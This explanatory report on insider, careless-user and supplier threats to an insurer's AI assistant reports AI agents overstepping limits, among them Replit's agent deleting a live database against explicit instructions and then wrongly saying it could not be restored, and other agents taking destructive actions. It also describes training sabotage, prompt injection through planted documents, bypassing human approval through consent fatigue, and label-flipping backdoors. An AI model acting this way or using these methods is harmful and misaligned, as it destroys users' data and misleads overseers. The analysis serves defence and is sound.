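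iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the first ruling ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, but rejected its claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. He also lost his internship pay, though by his account the 500,000 yuan is that pay plus legal costs. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. Tian's interference with a colleague's training jobs is established, since he admits it. The court's finding that he broke his contract is subject to the appeal.

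Former colleagues allege much more. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises statements from five of them, all named, that appeared on a web page the day the podcast came out. They say the sabotage began in March 2024, three months before the date ByteDance gives. They allege that Tian first added noise to the weights of a text encoder (a model that turns captions into numbers) used by an image-generation project, then moved on to a larger video project.

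The page also lists files that the team says it found in his personal directory. One reversed the optimiser, the part of a training program that adjusts the model at each step, so that the model moved towards larger errors. Another doubled the size of each step while the log still showed normal values. A third shuffled the training data according to the current time instead of using the usual fixed order, so nobody could reproduce a failed run to find its cause.

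Tian had not answered these claims by mid-October. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) warns that the claims are one side's account, but argues that they don't fit Tian's story of freeing up computers for other people. It gives two reasons, which are good ones if the files are his. The first project used fewer than 100 GPUs (the chips that train models), and a corrupted run wastes computing time without freeing it for anyone else.

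If the colleagues are right, he took advantage of being an insider. Faults scattered over several months looked like unreliable hardware, and the false log values hid one of the causes. iFeng reports a further allegation that he joined the meetings where the team tried to work out what was wrong, which an outsider with the same technical access could not have done.

Tian's colleagues say they caught him partly by luck. On 30 July, someone noticed strange edits to the data-loading code on one machine. The training logs had been no help for months, but the login records quickly settled the matter by showing that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it.

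### A deleted folder, a changed prompt and stolen files

A second Chinese case ended in a prison sentence. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes an engineer named Wang, who worked on AI-made short dramas. His company had moved his department's data to a new server cluster and told staff they were no longer allowed to use the old one. Everyone, including Wang, confirmed receipt. On 3 September 2024 he logged in to the old cluster with his existing account and looked for his department's folder, which wasn't there. He then opened the AI games department's folder and typed a command to delete everything in it.

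The command ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer. It affected about 89 terabytes, including models the company had developed and their training data. A court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. He lost his appeal on 26 June 2026. The report doesn't include a motive. Wang was still an employee, but on that cluster he was like a former employee whose password still works, because the company had withdrawn his permission by message without disabling his password.

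At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the target was the system prompt of the chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. In February 2025 users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. It promised to add checks on prompt changes, monitor Grok round the clock and publish the prompts.

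xAI didn't name the person responsible for the May change or give a motive. Its statement therefore leaves open whether this was malice, a stolen account or another attempt to help. The case is useful anyway because it fits none of the basic attacks. The training data and the weights stayed the same, so it wasn't poisoning. Nor was it prompt injection, because the unwanted text was in the developer's own instructions. An analyst who works only from the list of basic attacks will probably leave out the people who can edit the prompt.

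In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the computer systems on which Google trains its models. Prosecutors said that he copied material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. They also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work. He had dealings with one Chinese technology company and founded another, so he doesn't fit neatly under either "malicious" or "recruited". Under either label, the case shows that attendance records can be unreliable, because a colleague can help to fake them.

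### Why cases don't give a rate

The rate of insider attacks can't be calculated from such cases, because there is no count of all incidents, including those that nobody noticed or made public, and no count of everyone with similar access.

The missing incidents could change the answer enormously. If companies detect 50% of insider attacks and 10% of those become public, each public case stands for 20 attacks. If they detect 10% and 1% of those become public, each stands for 1,000. The public cases give no reason to prefer either assumption. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024, and Fortune (2024) reports that it confirmed this only in October, after posts about the affair had spread on Chinese social media. Crude attacks are also more likely to become public, because a deletion that runs for 17 hours is hard to miss, while an engineer who copies one file may leave little trace.

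A company's own clean record is weak evidence too. Suppose the insurer has employed twelve engineers for five years without a known incident. That is 60 engineer-years. If each engineer has a chance $p$ of attacking in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no attacks is

$$(1-p)^{60}$$

which stays above 5% as long as $p$ is below about 4.9%. So the record is compatible with a risk of almost 5% per engineer per year, and this assumes that the insurer would have noticed every attack. The true figure is probably much lower, but the record can't show it. What the cases do offer an analyst is a list of routes that people have used and of the records that exposed them.

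### Insiders in Anthropic's security standard

AI companies face the same question when they decide which attackers their security must withstand. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published several versions of its answer. Its ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to stop people stealing the weights of models that could, for example, help someone with basic technical training make biological weapons. (ASL stands for "AI Safety Level".)

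The standard lists attackers by type. Its scope includes criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Academic taxonomies rarely attempt this kind of attacker typology, but the standard's footnote on employees raises a difficulty.

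In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Six weeks later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A "basic" insider has no standing access and cannot request temporary access.

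These definitions classify insiders by access rather than skill. A new engineer counts as sophisticated if they can request an hour on the right system, while a brilliant programmer in another department without that access counts as basic. The standard therefore covers the employees who would find it hardest to reach the weights and excludes those who would find it easiest. It is also unclear about combinations of attackers, such as when a corporate espionage team, which is in scope, recruits a sophisticated insider, who is not.

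Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. For weapons, it is worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and it thinks a universal jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards on almost any question) is a more likely cause than theft. It thinks the few employees who could steal the weights don't change the risk much. For models that can automate research, it said the danger comes mainly from sabotage by the AI systems, which doesn't depend on theft.

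The first reason holds for an employee who steals a model for his own use, but it is weaker for one who posts the weights online, because a single theft then gives any number of people a model without safeguards. Anthropic could reply that very few employees would do this, but the cases above cannot show whether that is true.

Critics also objected to the timing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. In the same month, Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had put the standard into effect and that Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under it. Other readers have argued over whether "insider" includes staff of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, since the footnote defines two sorts of insider but not the word itself.

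A developer can still have defences against an attacker it leaves out of scope. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for controls that would affect engineers with access to the weights, including approval by more than one person, temporary access with a stated reason, and fake model weights as bait for intruders. The 2025 wording removed the claim that such controls would be enough against those engineers.

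Anthropic later set a more ambitious goal in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. This plan is tied to models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. For the same models, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against malicious employees with the highest access, "up to and including the company's CEO". The blogger Zvi welcomed this recommendation in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

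### Controls and their costs

The simplest control on insiders is two-person approval, in which a change takes effect only after a second authorised person accepts it. One insider's legitimate authority is then no longer enough. This works only if the software enforces it, because people can get round a review process, as someone did with xAI's in May 2025.

Separating duties limits what each person can do alone. If one group prepares the training data, another runs the training and a third releases the finished model, someone in the first group who poisons the data can't also remove the test that would expose it. The author of a change should not choose its reviewer, because a malicious author would pick someone who approves changes without reading them.

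Signed records protect data and code after approval. The system computes a fingerprint of each file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and the approver signs it with a private key. Before each training run, the system computes the fingerprints again and stops if any differ. This check could have caught two of the acts alleged at ByteDance, the noise in the text encoder and the edits to the data-loading code, if someone other than the insider controlled the checking program. It would not catch a label that was already wrong when the approver signed the file.

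System prompts, payment limits and content filters need the same treatment as code, with a second approver, a signed version and a record of who changed which line. They are easy to overlook because changing one takes a minute and requires no training run. If a company publishes its system prompt, as xAI promised to do, outside readers may notice a strange instruction, but publication also helps people who want to get around the prompt's instructions.

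Logs should go to people outside the team whose work they record, and the team should not be able to delete them. An engineer may still be able to write false values into a training log, as the former ByteDance colleagues allege, but he then has to make them match login and file records he doesn't control.

All of this takes money and time. Anthropic expects its ASL-3 standard to require 5–10% of employees to work on security or related tasks. Approvals also delay urgent repairs, so most companies will want an emergency route that lets one person act immediately and have the change reviewed the next morning. Attackers will want to use that route too, so somebody has to review every use of it.

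Surveillance of staff also causes problems that are harder to budget for. Suppose a program watches the insurer's twelve engineers and wrongly flags an innocent working day 1% of the time. Over 220 working days it will raise about 26 false alarms, in a year that may have no real attack. The company will either question an honest employee each time or get used to ignoring alarms. Complete logs can also identify people who report misconduct. Anthropic promises staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its policy, and to keep such a promise, a company that logs everything has to leave the reporting channel out of the logs. It is better to keep close records of changes to data, weights, prompts and limits than to record everything an engineer types.

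### The insurer's twelve engineers

If the insurer copied the scope rule in Anthropic's version 2.2, all twelve engineers would count as sophisticated and be out of scope, while the 300 claims staff would count as basic and be in scope. Anthropic's reasons for the rule don't apply to the insurer because they concern catastrophic harm from stolen weights. The insurer is mainly worried about false payments and leaked files, either of which one engineer could cause alone.

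A rough calculation shows how much a second approver would help. Assume, purely for illustration, that each engineer has a 1% chance in a given year of turning malicious, being recruited or losing his account to a thief, independently of the others. The chance that this happens to at least one of the twelve is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11.4\%$$

and the chance that it happens to two or more is about 0.6%. If every change needs two engineers and an honest approver always spots a bad one, the yearly risk falls from 11.4% to at most 0.6%. If honest approvers miss 30% of bad changes, it falls only to about 3.8%. Most of what remains then comes from poor reviewing, so the insurer would gain more from giving reviewers enough time than from adding a third signature. The assumption of independence is also generous, since an outsider who has recruited one engineer may ask him to introduce another.

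The insurer has time to review changes properly if it reviews only the ones that matter. If the team makes 40 changes a week and each takes half an hour to review, reviewing them all takes 20 hours, or half of one engineer's working week. Perhaps ten of the 40 touch the training data, the weights, the prompt or the checks on payments, and reviewing only those takes five hours.

The four kinds of insider then lead to different entries in the threat model:

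| Kind of insider | What the insurer might see | Most useful control | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious engineer | An ordinary change with a plausible reason | A second approver from another group | A change too subtle for the approver |
| Coerced or recruited engineer | The same, perhaps more skilled than his usual work | A safe way to report threats, as well as the second approver | Two engineers recruited by the same person |
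| Thief using an engineer's account | A login at an odd hour or from a new device | A physical security key, and a call to the engineer before release | A thief who takes over a laptop after its owner has logged in |
| Engineer who has left | Activity on an account that should be closed | Closing accounts and replacing shared keys on the last day | Changes made before leaving |

The easiest insider problem to fix is a former engineer whose account still works months after they left. Someone should compare the list of live accounts with the payroll every week, and should try the old passwords rather than rely on an email saying that access has ended. When an engineer resigns, a colleague should also review their recent changes to the training data and the prompt.

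The engineers should not control the payment limit, which any of the twelve can now raise from 500 euros. If the finance department controls it, in a system that the engineers can't edit, even two engineers working together can't raise it. They could still plant the repair-shop backdoor, but they would have to take the money 500 euros at a time, and finance would see the shop's total growing.

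## Adding careless users who mean no harm

Two-person approval and signed records defend against someone who intends harm, whether an engineer or a thief with the engineer's password. A claims handler who pastes a customer's file into a public chatbot means no harm, and most people would hesitate to call him an attacker, but he has still sent the file outside the company.

### Whether accidents belong in a threat model

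Some researchers would leave careless users out on principle. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, argue that safety should deal with unintended harm and security with deliberate attacks, because the two need different tools. They give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short value computed from the message that shows whether noise has changed it. A checksum doesn't protect against an attacker who rewrites the message, because she can compute a new one. Detecting her changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

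Defences against attackers often work against accidents too, although a defence designed for accidents may fail against an attacker. A message authentication code, which uses a secret key to detect tampering, also detects random noise. A backup restores a folder whether someone deleted it out of spite or by mistake, and a payment limit caps the loss from a typing error as well as from fraud. If a company assigns accidents to one team and attacks to another, each team may also assume that the other is responsible for careless users.

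NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* already provides suitable terms for a wider view. It starts from "threat source", which covers accidents, equipment failures and natural disasters as well as attackers, and uses "adversary" and "attack" only where there is hostile intent. In its example, a server might go offline because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut.

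The guide lists two accidental sources, ordinary users and administrators. It rates adversaries on capability, intent and targeting, but rates accidental sources only on the range of their effects, from minimal to sweeping. That range depends largely on access, so an analyst who has made an access table already has much of the information needed to rate it. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning deals with attacks, so anyone who starts from it will also need the older guide to cover accidents.

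A taxonomy can cover accidents and still leave out careless users. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues from Microsoft and Harvard, lists 11 intentional failures and six unintentional ones. The unintentional ones are all failures of the model or its testing, such as a system that exploits a loophole in its reward, one that can't cope with noisy images or one that nobody tested in realistic conditions. Neither group includes a clerk who carelessly leaks a file, although readers may assume that "unintentional" covers him. Microsoft kept a similar division in its taxonomy for AI agents, which sorts failures by safety or security and by whether they are new, according to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

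Careless users belong in an attacker typology, which should list everyone who can cause harm. It should have a column for intent, so that nobody mistakes them for suspects. Defenders of the narrower view are right that worst-case testing doesn't suit careless users, because it looks for the most damaging input an attacker could choose, and careless users don't choose inputs to cause damage. For these users, the analyst needs to know how often mistakes happen and how far their effects spread.

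### Causing harm and carrying it in

A careless user can cause harm directly, as the handler did with the chatbot. He can also let in someone else's attack by opening a document with hidden instructions, installing an unsafe add-on or approving an AI agent's request without reading it. Only the second kind of mistake is part of an attacker's plan, and the attacker can keep trying different employees until one of them makes it.

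Schemes that treat the user as trusted have trouble classifying the carrier. They classify whoever wrote a planted document as an outsider with black-box knowledge and no access to internal files. But once a handler asks the assistant to read the document, the hidden instructions may run with the handler's access, which includes other people's claims. The usual division of prompt injection into direct and indirect doesn't help, because it either treats the user as the writer of the hostile text or leaves the user out. NIST's guide lists adversaries who induce authorised users to disclose information by mistake, but it puts this among the adversary's actions and the careless user in a separate table of threat sources, so the analyst has to connect them.

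With add-ons for AI agents, a lot can depend on one click. In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examine packages of written instructions and scripts that teach an agent a new task. They assume that an attacker can't force anyone to install a particular package and has to wait for the user or the agent to choose it. One approval then lasts for all future sessions and covers whatever the package tells the agent to do, even if its author, or someone who has stolen the author's account, later rewrites the instructions.

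Attackers have used this route on a large scale. Li and colleagues cite a February 2026 campaign that involved at least 1,184 packages in one marketplace, and a July campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations and collected passwords and access keys. Some of those installations were on automated build machines, so the July campaign probably affected fewer people than the figure suggests.

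Carelessness is only partly to blame, because the system's designers decided that a user's choice to install a package would be permanent. Even a user who read every line of a package on the day he installed it would still be exposed to a change made the following week.

### Harmless data that weakens a model

Engineers can be careless users too, and one of their mistakes is specific to machine learning. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but an engineer who later fine-tunes a model can weaken that training, even with data that contains nothing harmful.

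In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that are now old, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary, widely used instruction data and then sent them harmful requests. After training on one such dataset, Llama 2 gave fully harmful answers to about 16% of the requests, up from under 1%. Openly harmful training examples weakened safety far more.

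Some later accounts are more alarming. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) warns that as few as 100 benign examples can severely degrade a model's safety, and that toxicity filters miss such examples. But in one of the studies it cites for this, researchers chose benign examples that resembled harmful ones. An engineer who picked 100 at random should expect less damage.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) help explain which harmless training data can make a model less safe. They think the cause is examples that the model would at first refuse, because training on them teaches it to stop refusing. To test this, they inserted alarming words into harmless instructions and trained a Llama model to give the original, harmless answers.

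When they scattered four such words through each instruction, the trained model failed to refuse 69% of harmful test requests, compared with only 5% when they put the same words at the end. Yet before training, the model had refused about nine in ten of the altered instructions in both cases. Their explanation is that a model can learn to ignore words in a fixed place, but has to become less inclined to refuse when the words could be anywhere. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a reply counted as a failure if it contained no refusal phrase, whether or not it was useful to a criminal.

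Wang and colleagues then deliberately built a larger dataset to have this effect. Ordinary benign data did comparatively modest damage in their tests, so the larger dataset shows what is possible but is little evidence of what a typical company's data would do.

The insurer might accidentally come close to the dangerous conditions. Claims files describe arson, assaults and overdoses, and a model may refuse to discuss some of them. Fine-tuning on the handlers' decisions would then teach it to answer where it used to refuse, and the wording would vary too much for the model to learn a shortcut instead. It is unclear whether this would weaken its other refusals, but the insurer can find out by sending the model the same few hundred harmful requests before and after each round of fine-tuning.

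*DataShield* (2026) divides the many proposed fixes into those that protect the model's weights and those that work on the data. It takes the second approach, filtering out the examples that do the damage. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) tries to repair the model afterwards with a single example. It says earlier defences make the model less useful, need a lot of extra data or correct too little.

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a defence that limits how far fine-tuning can change the opening words of an answer. An attack using only benign data still often succeeded against it. The before-and-after test is still needed, whatever filter or repair is used.

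### Agents that do damage under harmless instructions

A computer-use agent operates a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Several teams have tested what such agents do when the user's request is innocent.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for innocent requests that lead an agent to cause harm. In one of their examples, a user asks for a restricted account on a computer and the agent enables password logins for the whole system. They began with 66 ordinary tasks and wrote 361 variations, each with a possible harm in mind. A language model then reworded each request up to ten times, using failed attempts to guide later ones, while other models checked that the request still sounded like one a user might innocently make.

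With the agent Claude 4.5 Haiku, this search found a harmful outcome for up to 72.5% of the variations on operating-system tasks and 60.8% of the variations on tasks involving several applications. The agent had done no harm in five runs of each original request, so fairly small changes in wording led to the harmful outcomes. An automated judge rated about a tenth of the outcomes as high or critical in severity, and human reviewers confirmed about 80% of the harms they checked.

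The researchers kept rewording requests until something went wrong, so these rates don't show how often harm occurs in everyday use. The results are more useful as a guide to which requests are risky. For example, vague requests to clean up led agents to delete too much. The wordings also caused harm with agents they weren't designed for. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of 117 confirmed requests did so in at least one of three attempts.

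Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, wrote 300 tasks by hand and split them into two kinds that roughly match the careless user's two parts. In the first kind, the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing page that the user asks the agent to fill in. In the second, the agent creates the harm, for example by forwarding someone outside the company a document that contains passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm in 73% of all tasks. Its average was 82% across the categories of the first kind and 62% across those of the second.

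The team counted a task as harmful if any of three runs went wrong, which gives a higher figure than a single run would. When they divided the work among several agents running the same model, the figure rose to 92.7%. They explain the rise by saying that an agent given one small piece of a job can't see what the whole job will do.

More recent models do better, with a complication. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks in which no single screen looks dangerous. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The agent has to combine these facts before confirming the booking.

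General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Qwen and similar developers confirmed the harmful action in 71–92% of runs without extended reasoning and in 18–52% with it. They had nearly always opened the page containing the decisive fact. In more than 80% of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the conflict appeared in its reasoning, but it went ahead anyway. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol caused harm in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five configurations tested left much of the safe work undone. Zhou and colleagues judged only GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort to be both safe and useful. It caused harm in 3.6% of runs and completed 84% of the safe tasks.

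Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a more careful user could have prevented the harm. When the user added one sentence stating the danger, the general-purpose models' rate of harmful actions fell to between 1% and 22%. The same sentence stopped far fewer agents when they read it in a colleague's email. Designers can't count on users to supply this warning, however. A user who knew that the water was too hot for Mei would probably not ask for the booking, and people delegate such tasks partly to avoid reading the pages themselves.

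### Leaked files and deleted databases

A real case shows the same division of responsibility. In March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. It had more than 12,000 rows of information about people in a programme for flood-affected homes, including names, addresses and some health details. The state government disclosed the leak in October and said up to 3,000 people might be affected, though it had found no sign that a third party had obtained the data.

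The contractor chose the wrong tool, and the chatbot accepted the file, as it was built to do. The authority also contributed, because its systems let a contractor export the whole spreadsheet and send it to an outside website.

Security training does not always prevent the same mistake. Politico reported in January 2026 that the acting head of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. None was classified. His department blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff, but he had asked for and received an exception. Automated alerts flagged the uploads, but only after he had sent the documents. He misjudged what he could share, and his employer had removed the control that would have stopped him.

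Deletions by coding agents are harder to classify. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. He told it to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Agents that break explicit instructions need their own category. Lemkin was careless only in relying on an instruction to protect live data. Replit had given the agent the power to delete that data during development work, and later announced that it would separate test databases from live ones.

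Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, blamed himself for a similar loss in early 2026. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move another website onto the course site's cloud account, although the agent had advised him to keep the two sites apart. He used Terraform, a program that keeps a file listing everything it manages, and had left that file on an old computer. Without it, the agent created duplicates. When he supplied the file, the agent ran a command that destroyed everything listed in it, including the course site's database with two and a half years of students' work.

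The automatic backups were deleted too, and Amazon, which hosted the site, took about a day to restore the data from a copy it still had. Grigorev had let the agent run such commands without checking them, and the agent had picked the most destructive way to tidy up. He had also set up the system himself and left the database without protection against deletion. In a larger company, the user and the designer would probably have been different people, each with some reason to blame the other.

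### Comparing the controls

The four cases call for different controls because only some of the harm can be undone. Backups are the best protection against deletion, provided that the person or agent who deletes the data has no control over them. Backups don't help once a spreadsheet has leaked to another company's computers.

Narrow permissions help in both situations. An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, however vague the request, and a contractor who can open only one record at a time can't paste 12,000 rows. Narrow permissions also limit the damage a carrier can cause, since hidden instructions gain only the access of whoever opens them. But they are inconvenient, and people who often run into limits ask for exceptions, as the head of CISA did. Those with the most authority are the most likely to get them.

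Safe defaults matter because few users change settings. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four popular agents that people run on their own computers and extend with add-ons. Several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities, and running the agents securely took detailed knowledge and careful configuration. A user who keeps the default settings of such an agent has made no particular mistake, and the designer could reasonably have expected him to keep them.

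Confirmation prompts take the least work to add, and they are probably the easiest control to overrate. Microsoft's security testers spent a year attacking deployed agents, and *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that bypassing human approval was the failure they exploited most consistently. One method was consent fatigue, in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them. Another was to divide a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. Microsoft gives no count of attempts or successes. Some attacks needed no approval after the user had started the agent, so better prompts would not have stopped them.

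Anthropic said in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. This is consistent with approving out of habit, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the requests were probably harmless and careful readers would have approved them too. To measure habit, a company would have to plant requests that people ought to refuse and count how many they approve.

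Microsoft recommends reserving the strictest approvals for actions that are hard to reverse or have wide effects. It also advises designers to build the approval prompt from the commands the agent is about to run, because an agent under an attacker's influence may describe a dangerous action in harmless words. If the prompt shows "update customer records" when the command deletes them, even a handler who reads every word will approve the deletion.

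### The insurer's 300 claims staff

Training would be the insurer's obvious response, and it works better against direct mistakes than against carrying. If training halves the number of files that handlers paste into chatbots, it halves the leaks. Suppose instead that a criminal sends every handler a planted invoice, and that each has a 2% chance of opening it and approving what follows, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

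$$1 - 0.98^{300} \approx 99.8\%$$

If each handler's chance of opening the invoice were halved to 1%, the chance that at least one of them opens it would still be about 95%. To bring that below 50%, the average handler would have to open fewer than one in about 430 such invoices. The insurer should therefore assume that somebody will open the invoice, and should limit the damage that can follow.

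The most useful limit is on what the assistant can access. While it reads a customer's invoice, it should have access only to that customer's file. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send out the files of all 50,000 customers, the assistant could then send only the file of the customer who sent the invoice.

Approval prompts need a limit as well. Suppose the assistant asks each handler for approval 40 times a day and each request takes 15 seconds to read. That takes ten minutes per handler and 50 hours of paid time across the company each day. Over 220 working days, handlers would see 2.64 million requests. If one in 100,000 is dangerous and tired handlers catch a fifth of those, about 21 would get through each year.

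Suppose instead that the assistant asks each handler for approval only twice a day, for actions that are hard to reverse, and that handlers spend a minute on each request. Total review time falls to ten hours a day. If handlers catch four-fifths of the dangerous requests, about five get through, provided that every dangerous action still needs approval. These figures are invented, but the insurer could replace the guessed catch rates with measured ones by planting a few test requests each month.

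| What a handler might do | Part played | What the system's designers contribute | Most useful control | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paste a customer's file into a public chatbot | Causes the harm | No approved tool for summaries | An approved chatbot, with the others blocked on work computers | A photograph of the screen taken with a phone |
| Ask the assistant to "tidy up" old claims | Causes the harm | Power to close many claims at once | A list of the affected claims before anything changes, and a way to reopen them | A customer who gives up after a wrong rejection |
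| Have the assistant read a planted invoice | Carries an attack in | Access to every customer's file | Access to one customer's file at a time | A false payment on that customer's claim |
| Approve a payment unread | Either | Too many requests | Fewer requests, and an overnight delay before money leaves | A false claim that looks ordinary the next morning |
| Install an add-on for an AI agent | Carries an attack in | One approval that lasts indefinitely | A short approved list, with a new review after every change | A fault that the reviewer misses |

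The overnight delay lets the insurer undo a payment, but it makes honest customers wait a day. The insurer could apply the delay only to claims on which the assistant and the handler together spent less than a minute.

Handlers also need to be able to report their mistakes without fear of punishment. After a leak, the insurer may have to warn customers and ask the chatbot's owner to delete the file, and it can't do either until it knows about the leak. A handler who expects to lose his job for pasting a file has a strong reason to hide it, so an employer that treats him as a malicious insider will hear about fewer leaks.

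Handlers who approve recommendations out of habit could also damage the next version of the assistant, because the mistakes they approve without reading would enter the training data as human judgements. The insurer should record whether the handler saw a recommendation before deciding. For some claims, it could hide the recommendation until the handler has decided, and then train only on those decisions.

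## Adding data vendors and other suppliers

The claims handlers' decisions make up 160,000 of the insurer's training examples. The other 40,000 come from the labelling vendor, whose staff the insurer doesn't hire, train or supervise. If someone there tampers with the examples, the insurer may not find out unless the vendor notices and chooses to report it.

### One training example from start to finish

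Suppose the insurer sends the vendor 40,000 customers' documents to label. One of the documents is a repair shop's invoice for a new bumper. The vendor passes it to a subcontractor that employs ten of the 25 labellers, and one of those ten marks it "approve". A reviewer at the vendor checks one label in 20. An engineer at the vendor combines the documents and labels into a file, and an engineer at the insurer adds the file to the fine-tuning data.

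| Who handles the example | What they could alter | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Repair shop | The wording of the invoice | A claims handler, if the claim looks false |
| Labeller | The labels on about 1,600 documents | The vendor's reviewer, for one label in 20 |
| Subcontractor's manager | The labels on about 16,000 documents | The vendor's reviewer, for one label in 20 |
| Vendor's reviewer | Any label he checks | Nobody, unless someone checks his work |
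| Vendor's engineer, or a thief with the engineer's password | Every label and every document | The insurer, if it compares the documents with its own copies; perhaps nobody for the labels |
| Insurer's engineer | Everything | The second approver |

The labels are harder to protect than the documents. The insurer can compare each returned invoice with the original to check that it is unchanged, but it has no original labels to compare, and a fingerprint can't show that a label was already false when the file arrived.

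### Four kinds of supplier threat

NIST's taxonomy has a class for supply-chain attacks, but an analyst still has to work out whether the supplier is the attacker, a victim or merely careless.

A malicious vendor is a company whose owners or managers decide to tamper with the data. They can change any label, write false quality reports and tell their staff what to say to an inspector. They also risk losing the contract, their reputation and other customers.

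A compromised vendor is an honest company that an intruder has broken into. The intruder may be able to change as much as the owners could, but he has to hide from the staff, who will usually want to help the insurer once they find him. The insurer can reasonably ask this vendor for an early warning, which a malicious vendor would not give.

A dishonest annotator works for an honest vendor and falsifies his own labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes someone who can change only the label as arguably the most realistic attacker on preference data (records of which answers people prefer). At the insurer, an annotator who can't edit documents needs ones that already name a repair shop to plant a backdoor for it. If one document in 1,000 names the shop, he will see one or two among his 1,600, and the batch of 40,000 will contain about 40. The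 vendor's engineer could add the name to thousands more.

The insurer can easily remove that advantage by keeping its own copies of the documents and importing only the labels. Nobody at the vendor could then add a trigger, although the shop's owner could still submit extra invoices before the insurer sends the documents out.

A negligent vendor means no harm but hires too few people, pays them by the item or lets them ask a chatbot for the answers. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of mistakes in research on language-model security, warns that labels generated by models can be inaccurate. These errors may also be systematic, because labellers who use the same chatbot may copy the same mistake.

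The damage from negligence depends on how much of the data is bad. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of random corruption. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, and found that its relative increase on clean text roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

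where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share and $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants. They proved that under the usual smoothness assumptions $a$ should be 2, so that halving the share of bad data would cut the damage to a quarter. Their experiments gave exponents that were not whole numbers and that varied with the model's size and the length of training. These were general-purpose models in their first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, so the constants tell the insurer nothing about its own assistant. But the general pattern suggests that a few hundred random mistakes among 200,000 examples would do little harm, and that ordinary accuracy tests would reveal a much larger number. Neither is true of a backdoor.

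### Poisoning data from the web

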